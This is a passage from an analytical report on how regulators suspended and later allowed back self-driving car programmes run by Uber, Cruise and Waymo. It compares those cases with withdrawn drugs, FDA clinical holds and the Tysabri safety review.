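Before the crash, Uber's cars drove at up to 45 mph, by day and night, with one operator. Testing resumed on a much smaller scale, with two cars driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, each with two staff on board and no passengers (Edelstein, *Uber Self-Driving Cars Are Back on Public Roads Since Fatal Crash*). The cars went out only in daylight, on weekdays and in good weather (The Business Journal, 2018).

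These limits were mostly Uber's own choice. Pennsylvania's approval covered all of Allegheny County and allowed speeds above 25 mph with a second person in the car, as The Business Journal (2018) had reported two days earlier. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, Uber was still testing only on the one-mile loop.

The low speed and the second operator reduced the danger, but the cars drove too little for a first year without a serious crash to show much about their safety. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles, before the fatal crash. Two cars driving at 25 mph for eight hours every weekday, without stopping, would need more than five years to cover that distance.

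The NTSB's account also doesn't mention any number or event that would have automatically stopped the tests again. The closest thing was a new procedure that let any employee report a concern and request a suspension. That depended on somebody noticing a problem and speaking up, and on a manager agreeing to stop.

### How far Uber had earned the return

Uber could find the technical cause without waiting for the final report, because it had the car's logs and NTSB investigators told it about safety problems as they uncovered them. Its repairs also addressed that cause. For instance, keeping an object's past positions should help with anything the software has trouble labelling, not only a woman pushing a bicycle.

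There was less evidence that the repairs worked, and most of it came from Uber. The company simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. The software needed to pass this test more than any other, but it was also the test Uber's engineers could best prepare for. Uber also said its cars had completed more than 70 test-track scenarios without a safety-related failure, as they had to before going on public roads.

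However, Edelstein cites a New York Times report that the cars were missing Uber's internal benchmarks only weeks before the restart and, according to internal emails, reacted 20 percent slower than a human driver. Slower reactions are less dangerous at 25 mph than at 45 mph, which may be partly why Uber chose the lower speed. The missed benchmarks and slow reactions still suggest that Uber fixed the specific failures behind Herzberg's death before it got the cars to drive well in general.

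Independent checking was the weakest part of the case when testing restarted. Uber commissioned an outside review of its safety practices, with advisers including Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB. The review led to real changes, including the new safety department, but Uber had chosen the reviewers. Pennsylvania's transport department had no such tie to the company, and it did not simply approve applications as submitted. It demanded more documents or explanations from all six companies that applied for permits. However, applying was voluntary, the department was reviewing plans and assurances, and the NTSB does not mention any test of the cars by the state.

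Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, was glad that Uber had asked for permission, since it had earlier suggested it might not, but he objected to its tone. Days before the crash, an internal email had warned of frequent crashes and serious problems with the system and staff. When the email became public in December, Uber replied that it had "every confidence" in its team's work. Smith thought the company needed "more circumspection and second-guessing". The NTSB later concluded that attitudes within the company had helped cause the crash. Such attitudes are hard to verify, and a software test cannot show that a company's safety culture has improved.

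The NTSB's assessment came eleven months after the restart and was fairly favourable. It concluded that restoring Volvo's braking reduced the risk of testing, but said only that the changes to supervision and safety management began to address the problems there. Uber's return depended much more on fixing problems than on waiting. Uber had found and repaired the technical faults, but its organisational changes were at an early stage and nobody independent had verified the result. The tight limits on the tests partly compensated for this.

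Arizona never lifted its suspension of Uber, because the company left the state. But Arizona did not fix its own part of the problem, the rules that had let Uber test with one operator and no application. The NTSB found in November 2019 that any other developer could still test there in the same way.

### Companies that paused without an accident

Some companies that had not hit anyone also stopped testing that March. Toyota paused its tests on American public roads, saying that the crash might have an emotional effect on its test drivers. The chipmaker Nvidia suspended its road tests and said it wanted to learn from the accident. Boston asked nuTonomy, a self-driving start-up, to halt its tests, then let it resume within weeks, after officials had reviewed its safety procedures.

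These companies had no known fault to repair, so it makes little sense to ask whether they earned the right to resume testing. Such a pause is useful if the company checks whether its own cars share the fault that caused another company's accident. nuTonomy's pause ended with an outside review of this general kind. Nvidia's stated reason could have justified waiting until the NTSB published its findings on the cause in November 2019, but Nvidia resumed testing on public roads well before then. A company that stops out of caution can usually restart when it likes, because nobody requires it to prove anything first.

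### The end of Uber's programme

California gave Uber a new testing permit in February 2020, less than three months after the NTSB's final report. That December, Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer, and to invest $400 million in the company. No Uber test car had killed anyone since Tempe. But Uber gave up the programme about three years before its safety management system was due to be complete, so its organisational changes never got far enough for anyone to judge them.

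Uber lost ground to Waymo during the nine months its cars were off the road. Edelstein notes that the two companies had once been about even, and that Waymo launched a commercial service in Arizona while Uber's programme was idle. Uber may already have been falling behind before the crash. According to Carolyn Said, its cars had been struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 miles in California. The companies drove in different places and may have counted interventions differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

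### Was nine months the right length?

The NTSB could establish the cause of the crash because the car had recorded nearly everything, including what the software predicted at each moment and where the operator was looking. The NTSB did not try to judge the length of the suspension, and no comparable data exists for doing so.

Restarting in the summer of 2018, as Uber had first hoped to do, would probably have been worse, because the software that avoided Herzberg in the simulation dates from September and Pennsylvania published its guidance only in July. But Uber could have put a second person back in each car within days. That change and a 25 mph limit might have made a summer restart safe enough, even with the old software.

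Waiting for the final report would have satisfied the mayor's original demand and given Pittsburgh an independent assessment before testing resumed. It might not have improved Uber's repairs much, because the NTSB's only recommendation to the company was to finish the safety management system it had already started. The delay would have harmed Uber more than the public, since the test cars carried no passengers and nobody depended on them.

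These are guesses about how one company would have behaved on a different schedule. Testing them would require comparing several companies that had similar faults and suspended testing for different lengths of time, but in 2018 Uber was the only company whose self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian.

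## California's orders against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

Since Uber's permit lapsed in 2018, California's DMV has had to decide whether to stop two companies whose driverless cars carried paying passengers. On 24 October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep running on city streets.

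Neither order has an end date. Cruise's suspension was still in effect when its robotaxi business ended. Before its order, Waymo had already suspended its freeway rides once in 2026 over the same kind of incident, then updated its software and restarted them.

### When the DMV can stop a company at once

The California DMV ordinarily has to give a company 30 days' written notice before it suspends a deployment permit, but it can act immediately for certain reasons. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) relied on two of them. The DMV had found, from how the cars performed, that they were "not safe for the public's operation", and it accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

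The California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit in a separate order the same day, under a rule that gave it less choice. The rule required an immediate suspension whenever a company's practices made one necessary for the safety of people on the road. The car in the crash had been running under the deployment permit, but the agency reasoned that Cruise's test cars might react the same way, and it did not have to prove that they would. It treated the test cars' continued operation as an unreasonable risk until it could determine whether they were safe.

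The California DMV's 2026 rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, change the standard for immediate suspension from "not safe for the public's operation" to "imminent hazard". The new standard is probably harder to meet, since a car can be unsafe without posing an immediate danger. Misrepresenting safety information is still a reason for immediate suspension. So is an open federal recall of the driving software, but then the DMV can stop only the recalled cars.

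A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order against its deployment permit, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The cars stay off the road until then. At the hearing, the company has to show why the suspension should not continue. The DMV's director or a hearing officer the director picks from the agency's staff makes the decision, so the agency reviews its own order.

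### What a request to return must contain

The DMV enclosed a reinstatement form with the order on Cruise's deployment permit. The form has spaces for a name, a signature and a date, but none for the cause of the incident, a description of the repair or test results.

The order required Cruise to stop until it had "demonstrated to the department" that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension". The California DMV said it had given Cruise the steps needed to apply to restart, but the order itself set no test, mileage requirement or outside reviewer. The agency could therefore ask for whatever the investigation showed to be relevant, but neither Cruise nor the public could tell from the order how much evidence would be enough.

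The 2026 rules are slightly more specific. Once the DMV is satisfied from a company's data that the company has addressed the deficiencies, it must lift the restriction, so it can't then keep the company off the road for an unrelated reason. However, the provisions on lifting restrictions and suspensions set no deadline for the DMV to make that decision.

Those provisions also set fewer requirements than the rules for an ordinary application. A company that wants to change the operating limits in its deployment permit must usually drive 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe, with a description of the evidence. The DMV may consult outside experts about it. The provision on lifting a restriction mentions none of these. The DMV can still demand all of them before it is satisfied, but a company seeking to return after a failure arguably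 should face at least the same written requirements as one seeking to expand.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, let Cruise expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had no milder sanction available, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

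At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Then, with the woman underneath, the car tried to pull over. It moved about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before it stopped again.

Officials from the California DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise's representatives the next day. According to the DMV, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government body. It asked for the missing footage, received it on 13 October and suspended the permits eleven days later.

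In its order, the DMV treated the dragging and the omission as separate grounds for suspension. The dragging suggested that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. A software update could correct the dragging but not the omission.

### Cruise after the order

Two days after the order, Cruise halted its driverless cars in every American city where they ran, although California had authority only within the state. In November it stopped its supervised and human-driven cars too. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

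Cruise also recalled 950 cars in early November. It told NHTSA that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so tried to clear the lane. After the update, the car would stay where it was in a crash like this one. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with regulators, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings of 3 October. They did not conclude that Cruise had meant to deceive anyone. By their account, staff relied on playing the full video instead of telling officials what had happened, and a poor internet connection may have kept the officials from seeing all of it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership,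 bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

This account differs from the DMV's on what appeared on the screen, but the two agree on what Cruise's staff failed to tell the officials. The firm's finding about intent deserves some caution because Cruise chose and paid the firm. Its criticism of management is easier to trust because it was not in Cruise's interest.

Three public bodies then penalised the company:

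| Body | Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the dragging |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report during a federal investigation |

All three penalties were for what Cruise failed to report rather than for how the car drove. NHTSA also required the company to file a plan for improving its reporting and to give the agency more information about its operations for at least two years. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution as long as Cruise kept to the terms of its settlement.

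Cruise returned to the road gradually, starting outside California. In April 2024 it sent out human-driven cars in Phoenix to collect mapping data. In May it began testing its software there with safety drivers, and Dallas and Houston followed that summer. In the autumn it brought a few cars back to Sunnyvale and Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, because the DMV had never suspended its permit for testing with a safety driver. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

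### Why the driverless permits never came back

The dragging fault explains why the suspension began, but it doesn't easily explain why it lasted, because Cruise had a remedy within about two weeks of the order. Doubts about other technical faults could reasonably have delayed reinstatement well into 2024. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that worked on the law firm's investigation, found that a camera captured the woman's legs but that the software detected them only briefly, without recognising or tracking a person. A car that stays still after a collision is safer whether or not it detects someone underneath, but the recall did not show that Cruise had improved its detection of people in that position. NHTSA was also investigating Cruise's cars for braking too hard, which had led to rear-end collisions. According to the California State Assembly paper, it closed that case in August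 2024 after another software recall.

There is better documentary evidence that Cruise had lost the regulators' trust. The DMV cited the omission as a reason for suspension, three other bodies punished the company for similar failures, and its own lawyers criticised how it treated regulators. Lost trust can also prolong a suspension that started with a technical fault. A regulator that cannot run the software has to rely on the company's logs, simulations and explanations. If the company left the worst part of a crash out of its first account, the regulator has good reason to ask for more evidence about the repair.

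Still, this evidence does not show that the DMV refused to reinstate Cruise. The Assembly paper says the company never regained its driverless permits, but it does not mention an application or a refusal. The DMV may have distrusted Cruise too much to approve a request, or Cruise may never have got as far as making one.

Arizona and Texas had not suspended Cruise, yet it was still using safety drivers in both states when GM withdrew its funding more than a year after the crash. This suggests that the California DMV's order was not the only obstacle. Cruise's own caution, federal scrutiny and doubts about whether the cars were ready probably held it back too.

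GM's costs best explain why the suspension became permanent, and the reasons GM gave were also commercial. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and it expected to save over $1 billion a year by combining Cruise's technology with its own work on driver assistance. That is more than $2.7 million a day, which exceeds the $2.1 million total of the three penalties.

The suspension probably contributed to those costs. Cruise earned no fares in San Francisco for more than a year while it paid its engineers and Waymo expanded. GM might have stopped anyway, and it's unclear from its public reasons how much the lost year mattered. Most likely, the crash and the omission caused the suspension, technical doubts and distrust made a quick return unlikely, and GM lost patience before the DMV had to decide. Carpenter's model allows for a withdrawal that no regulator decided on.

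### Waymo's first freeway stop

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In May 2026 several of its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post in which one passenger described a car that "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and drove away from the police. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month without a public order from the DMV.

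In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis with its fifth-generation driving system because they might enter closed lanes at highway speed, according to *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* (Dnistran). Waymo's report to NHTSA described more than a dozen such cases, Potter writes. The recall was a software update intended to help the cars handle construction and emergency road closures. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that freeway service began to return at the end of July, about ten weeks after it stopped.

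Waymo did more than wait before returning. It identified the situation that its cars handled badly, changed the software to deal with it and reported the change to the federal regulator, NHTSA. But a recall report is the manufacturer's own account, and NHTSA does not test a remedy before the manufacturer applies it. The evidence was weakest on whether the update worked in closures unlike those Waymo's engineers had prepared for.

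On 5 November, a little over three months after the restart, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were driving slowly across the lanes to hold vehicles back, a maneuver called a traffic break, so that somebody could clear debris from the road.

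Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the Route 101 incursion caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV called the incursions "recurring". Settling the disagreement with numbers would require knowing how many closures Waymo's cars had encountered since July and how many they had handled correctly. But the entry of three cars into the same closure suggests a shared error. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat a mistake until somebody closes the road to them, whereas human drivers who misread a set of cones usually do so independently.

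It is also possible that the software failed differently in November than in May. A new error would count in Waymo's favour on the recall, because the update might have fixed what it was meant to fix. But the difference matters little to a road worker behind the cones, because the repair failed to keep the cars out of closed work zones as intended.

### The freeway restriction

On 11 November the DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, for deployment and for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It had found that the freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard", a finding that lets it act immediately under the new rules. The incursions were the main reason. Dnistran describes the incident with the police as unrelated to the ban, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, said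 it contributed.

Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A spokesperson did not say how long the suspension would last, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company continued its service on city streets and kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

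Groveman said that the incursions had recurred "despite a prior restriction and corrective actions" after similar incidents on 18 May (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). He didn't specify whether he meant a restriction ordered by the DMV or Waymo's own pause. Whether the DMV accepted the repair before the July restart or Waymo alone judged it sufficient, the repair failed, so the DMV has good reason to ask for stronger evidence this time.

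The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". In 2023 the DMV had asked Cruise for "appropriate action". If the change in wording is deliberate, Waymo has to show that its repair works, which is closer to what an earned return requires. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not published a figure for "reliably" or a timetable for its review.

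*Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the freeway halt was still in place on 20 November. News coverage up to early December gives no sign that freeway service resumed.

Waymo may soon have to answer a similar question about another repair. Dnistran reports that in November NHTSA began investigating a software fix meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. A pattern of repairs that only partly work would be more worrying than any one of these faults, because it would cast doubt on how the company tests its fixes.

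### One kind of road or the whole permit

The two orders differ in how much they stopped and in how much the company could still do:

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the DMV stopped | All driverless rides and tests | Driverless rides and tests on freeways |
| What could continue in California | Tests with a safety driver | Driverless rides on city streets, and freeway tests with a safety driver |
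| Reason | Unsafe response to a pedestrian, and misrepresentation | Repeated entry into construction zones |
| Earlier, milder step | Voluntary cut of half the fleet | Freeway pause and software recall |
| What the company did elsewhere | Halted driverless cars in every city | Halted freeway rides in every market |
| Restart condition | "Appropriate action" | "Effective corrective actions" |

A partial restriction is easier to impose because it disrupts less. Popa reports that Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on city streets. Suspending the whole service would have stranded many of those passengers, and Waymo would probably have fought the order harder. The DMV imposed the freeway restriction less than a week after the Burlingame incident, although nobody had been hurt. In 2023 it took three weeks to suspend Cruise after a crash that seriously injured someone, though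 part of that delay came from the missing footage. The two cases fit Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that an agency with only a drastic sanction will hesitate to use it, but they can't prove that milder powers make a regulator act faster.

The DMV's response to an earlier Waymo failure supports the same conclusion. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually called its chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. The California State Assembly paper records no DMV action against Waymo over this. The new rules, which would have let the agency temporarily reduce the fleet, were still four months away.

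A partial restriction also puts less pressure on the company to restart early because it loses less money each week, as in the earlier worked example. Waymo still has most of its income and can afford to repair its freeway software properly. But if freeway rides bring in little, Waymo may move its engineers to something more profitable, and the restriction could drag on because nobody is working hard to end it. The DMV loses little from that delay, provided it doesn't lift the restriction just because time has passed.

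The main weakness of a partial restriction is that the fault may also affect the driving that is still allowed. City streets have construction zones and police cars too. If Waymo's software has trouble recognising closures on all kinds of roads, keeping it off freeways makes the mistakes less dangerous because the cars are slower, but doesn't prevent them. In 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's testing as well as its deployment because both fleets might share the fault. The same reasoning would support at least checking how Waymo's cars handle closures at lower speeds.

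The alternative also matters, since some passengers will take human-driven cars on the freeway instead. Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes covers all its driverless miles, so it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways.

Restricting where a company's cars drive can contain a driving fault more easily than dishonesty. A company that omits the worst part of a crash on a city street might do the same after one on a freeway, so restricting Cruise on one kind of road would not have answered the DMV's complaint. The DMV has not publicly accused Waymo of hiding anything. That may be the best reason for treating the companies differently, stronger than the difference in how badly people were hurt.

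### What permit records can and cannot show

The orders against Cruise give the date, the facts as the DMV understood them, the legal grounds and the condition for return. Outsiders usually learn much less when a company suspends its own product. The public can still learn of an order late. The DMV restricted Waymo on 11 November, but the San Francisco Business Times first reported it on 17 November, so passengers had no public explanation for the missing freeway routes for six days.

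Later summaries can also introduce mistakes. The Assembly paper says the DMV "revoked" Cruise's permit, but the agency had suspended it. Someone relying on the paper to compare suspensions would therefore misclassify Cruise's. The paper also dates GM's decision to October 2024, two months early.

Permit records are less useful for judging whether a repair works. The California DMV used to require companies to report disengagements, the times a test car left self-driving mode. It dropped the requirement in 2026 because the reports did not provide "meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The counts mixed dangerous failures with routine or cautious interventions, so a careful company could look worse than a reckless one. Companies now report system failures, hard braking during tests and cars that get stuck in traffic. The DMV previously learned about stuck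 cars only from social media and the news.

The new data would help to judge a restart, but they have gaps. A company with a deployment permit must report the total miles that each car drives, but it doesn't have to separate freeway miles. An outsider therefore could not use those totals to calculate how often Waymo's cars enter a closure per freeway mile before and after a repair. The California DMV also asks for a description of how the evidence supports a company's safety case rather than all the evidence, which it says can be "highly technical and voluminous". This is a reasonable way to save staff time, but the DMV's approval may then rest on the company's summary of its own tests.

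The DMV relies on the company for some of its records. When a police officer cites a driverless car for a traffic violation, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours in urgent cases. The police do not have to send a copy, and the Assembly paper says it is unclear how officers could check that the DMV had received a notice. After the Cruise case, it seems odd to rely on the company's candour again, and having the police send the DMV a copy would be a simple safeguard.

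The DMV has acted against only three companies since it began authorising self-driving cars. California has a procedure for returning to driverless operation, but none of the three has completed it. Pony.ai got back its permit to operate with a safety driver and later moved its operations out of California. Cruise closed its robotaxi business, and Waymo is still waiting to return to the freeways.

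## Withdrawn drugs: how many there are and which ones returned

California has stopped only three self-driving companies, too few to estimate how often a suspended product returns. Medicine has many more cases. Drug companies and regulators have taken hundreds of approved drugs off the market since the 1950s, and the FDA stops hundreds of drug trials a year. Few of the withdrawn drugs have come back, but many stopped trials restart within months.

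### Counting the withdrawals

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson's *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016) is the largest count of withdrawn drugs. They searched the World Health Organization's lists of banned products, regulators' websites, reference books on side effects and medical databases, and found 644 drugs that a company or regulator had withdrawn between 1950 and 2014. They excluded herbal and over-the-counter products, drugs withdrawn for purely commercial reasons and a few others. The remaining 462 were withdrawn because of a suspected harm, most often liver damage.

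The median time from the first published report of harm to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Reports of harm now appear sooner after a drug's launch than they used to, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the time between report and withdrawal. The lower median for newer drugs may be partly an artefact. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the review only if it was withdrawn by 2014, so the slowest withdrawals of recent drugs are missing.

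Most of these decisions were based on weak evidence. For 71 percent of the drugs, the best evidence before the first withdrawal was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 7 percent of the withdrawals. Among the 26 drugs launched since 2000, the share withdrawn on the basis of case reports fell to 35 percent. It makes sense to require less proof to stop selling a drug than to start, because a withdrawal, unlike a death, can be reversed. This lower standard also means that some of the withdrawn drugs were probably less harmful than they seemed.

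Countries often reached different decisions about the same drug. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39 percent) were withdrawn in a single country. The 39 percent probably overstates the disagreement, because some of those drugs may have been sold in only one country, and the review has no data on where each drug was sold. But some of the disagreement is real. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* found that some governments still listed withdrawn drugs, including the painkiller rofecoxib, among the medicines their health systems should stock.

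Few approved drugs are later withdrawn. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that Canada approved 528 new drugs between 1990 and 2009, and that 22 of them (4.2 percent) later left the market. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a US figure of less than 2 percent between 1950 and 2011.

### The few that returned

Onakpoya and colleagues included drugs that later returned, but their article doesn't count them separately. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, do so for the United States. They list 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026, and found four that came back:

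| Drug | Original use | Left | Why it left | How it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doxylamine | Nausea in pregnancy, insomnia, allergies | 1983 | Lawsuits over birth defects | In 2013, after researchers had disproved the link |
| Fenfluramine | Obesity | 1997 | Heart damage | For Dravet syndrome, a rare form of epilepsy |
| Alosetron | Irritable bowel syndrome | 2000 | Severe bowel damage | In 2002, with restrictions |
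| Tegaserod | Irritable bowel syndrome | 2007 | Heart attacks and strokes | In 2019, for women only |

Doxylamine returned because the suspected fault turned out not to exist. The other three drugs returned with the same dangers as before, for patients whose expected benefit was large enough to justify the risk. None of the four was repaired, because changing a drug's molecule makes it a different drug.

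Four of the 166 withdrawn drugs (2.4 percent) are listed as having returned, but this is a poor estimate of the chance that a drug suspended over a safety problem will return. Many of the 166 had become obsolete or unprofitable, and no one wanted them back. The list of returns also leaves out the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab, probably because Bindel and Seifert checked each drug's status in the FDA's Orange Book, which doesn't cover antibodies and other biological drugs. Natalizumab was off the market for only 15 months, and other short suspensions may be missing too.

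Who removed the drug also matters. Bindel and Seifert classify 88 of the drugs as discontinued by their makers and 78 as withdrawn by the FDA. A discontinued drug usually keeps its approval, and its maker can resume sales fairly easily, unless the FDA finds that it was discontinued for safety or effectiveness reasons. A withdrawn drug needs a new application and a full review. Three of the four drugs that returned had been discontinued. The FDA had withdrawn the fourth, fenfluramine, which came back for a different disease, so none of the 78 has returned to its original use.

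This is partly because the FDA withdraws the most dangerous drugs. The two groups are also not clearly separated. Bindel and Seifert list rofecoxib as banned by the FDA, although its maker, Merck, took it off the market itself.

Regulators elsewhere sometimes disagree with the American decision. Of the drugs still off the American market, 25 are on sale in at least one EU country, including 15 that the FDA itself withdrew. Conversely, alosetron and tegaserod, which the FDA allowed back, are not approved anywhere in the EU.

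### How a clinical hold works

Before a company can test a new drug on people in the United States, it has to apply to the FDA. The agency can then impose a clinical hold, which the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* define as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend an ongoing one. While an ongoing trial is on hold, no new patients may join it. Those already in it are expected to stop taking the drug, unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them.

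The director of the FDA division that reviews the drug decides whether to impose the hold and when to lift it. According to the FDA's internal manual *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), nobody more junior may make that decision. The FDA normally tries to settle the problem with the company first, but if patients are in immediate and serious danger, it can skip that step and impose the hold by telephone.

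The FDA can impose a hold because of an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury, or because the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk. It therefore doesn't have to show that the drug is dangerous.

The steps after that are quite specific:

1. Within 30 days of imposing the hold, the FDA sends the company a letter that gives the reasons and the steps the company must take.
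2. The company sends a "complete response", which has to address every deficiency in the letter.
3. If the response leaves something out, the FDA tells the company so within 14 days, and the clock for its decision doesn't start.
4. Once the response is complete, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold, keep it, or replace it with a partial hold, which allows some of the testing to go ahead.

The manual distinguishes between addressing a deficiency and resolving it. A company can answer every point in the letter and still fail to convince the FDA that the trial is safe. The FDA can also keep the hold in place because of a new problem it finds in the response. Under the manual, the trial stays stopped until the FDA tells the company it may proceed, even in the rare cases when the FDA misses its own deadline.

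Companies under a clinical hold therefore know better than Cruise did what they have to show and when they can expect an answer. But the public learns less, because the FDA has to keep its letters confidential. Outsiders usually hear of a hold only if the company announces it, and then only in the company's words.

A hold can extend to a related drug that has harmed nobody. In January 2026 the FDA stopped trials of two gene therapies made by the company Regenxbio after doctors found a brain tumour in one patient, who had received one of the therapies about four years earlier. The agency cited a risk that the two therapies might share, according to BioInsights' *Industry Insights* (2026). The DMV had reasoned the same way about Cruise's test cars.

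### How often the FDA lifts a hold

The FDA's drug centre imposed 380 clinical holds in fiscal year 2022, 121 of them partial, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. There is no complete record of how they ended, but several smaller sets of cases give some idea.

In the 2013 fiscal year, the drug centre received 1,410 first-time applications to test a drug on people and put 125 of them on hold within 30 days. Within a year, it had cleared 64 of them to proceed, after a median of 111 days. The usual problems were missing manufacturing data, inadequate animal studies or weak safeguards in the trial plan. Most of these trials had not started, so the holds resemble rejected permit applications more than suspensions after an accident.

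Clinical holds that follow an injury are a closer match to the suspension of an AI system after an incident. Between 2020 and 2022, companies announced 33 holds on cell and gene therapies, most commonly after a patient died or suffered some other harm. By the time researchers stopped counting, the FDA had lifted about 80 percent of them, after an average of 6.2 months. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) covers 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs from 2016 to 2021. The 29 that involved toxic effects took a median of 74 days to resolve, and the seven that involved manufacturing took a median of 108.

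The FDA resolves toxic effects faster than manufacturing problems, probably in part because a company can respond to toxicity by changing the trial. It can lower the dose, exclude the most vulnerable patients or test patients' blood more often, and it can write these changes into the trial plan within weeks. A manufacturing problem may require new batches and new tests. This explanation fits the cell and gene therapy holds, where the FDA most often asked for changes to the trial plan. There were only seven manufacturing cases, though, so the difference could also be due to chance.

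If this explanation is right, many trials restart with the same drug under tighter limits. That remedy is reasonable, but it is more like Uber's 25 mph limit than the company's software repairs. The figures measure only how quickly trials restarted, and a fast restart could mean either an easy problem or a lenient review.

Publicly announced holds are not a random sample either, because small companies often have to tell investors about a hold, whereas a large company may not consider it important enough to announce. Snyder and colleagues found that a toxicity hold cut the market value of small and medium-sized companies by a median of 15 percent and had no such effect on large ones. Small companies therefore probably answer the FDA's letter faster.

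*Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* examined 298 suspensions, all of them decided by the companies themselves. Only about 9 percent of the trials restarted. A company that stops its own trial may have run short of money or lost faith in the drug, in which case nobody is trying to restart it, whereas a regulator's hold interrupts a company that wants to continue. The low restart rate is therefore not evidence that companies hold themselves to a higher standard than the FDA does. The same problem affects any comparison between AI systems that a regulator stopped and systems that their makers stopped.

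### Natalizumab and the review of 3,116 patients

The FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri) in November 2004 for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Its maker, Biogen Idec, withdrew it from sale three months later, after patients in its trials developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables people. The FDA put the trials on hold the same month.

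PML comes from a common virus that most people catch in childhood without noticing. The virus can attack the brain when the immune system is weak, and natalizumab alters the immune system. Doctors knew of three cases, but nobody could tell whether other patients had an infection that hadn't yet produced symptoms.

To look for more cases, researchers invited everyone who had taken natalizumab in a trial to be examined. According to the NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006), 3,116 people took part. Doctors took their medical histories, examined them and scanned their brains. They referred 44 people with suspicious results to an independent committee of three specialists, and none had the virus in their spinal fluid. That left the original three cases, or a risk of about 1 in 1,000 for patients who had taken the drug for an average of 17.9 months.

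Biogen Idec and its partner Elan helped pay for the examinations and scans, but government scientists ran the laboratory tests and the committee judged the results. This was a stronger independent check than Uber or Cruise ever went through.

The estimate was rough, since three cases among 3,116 people are consistent with a true risk of between about 0.2 and 2.8 per 1,000. The NIH also warned that the risk of longer treatment was unknown.

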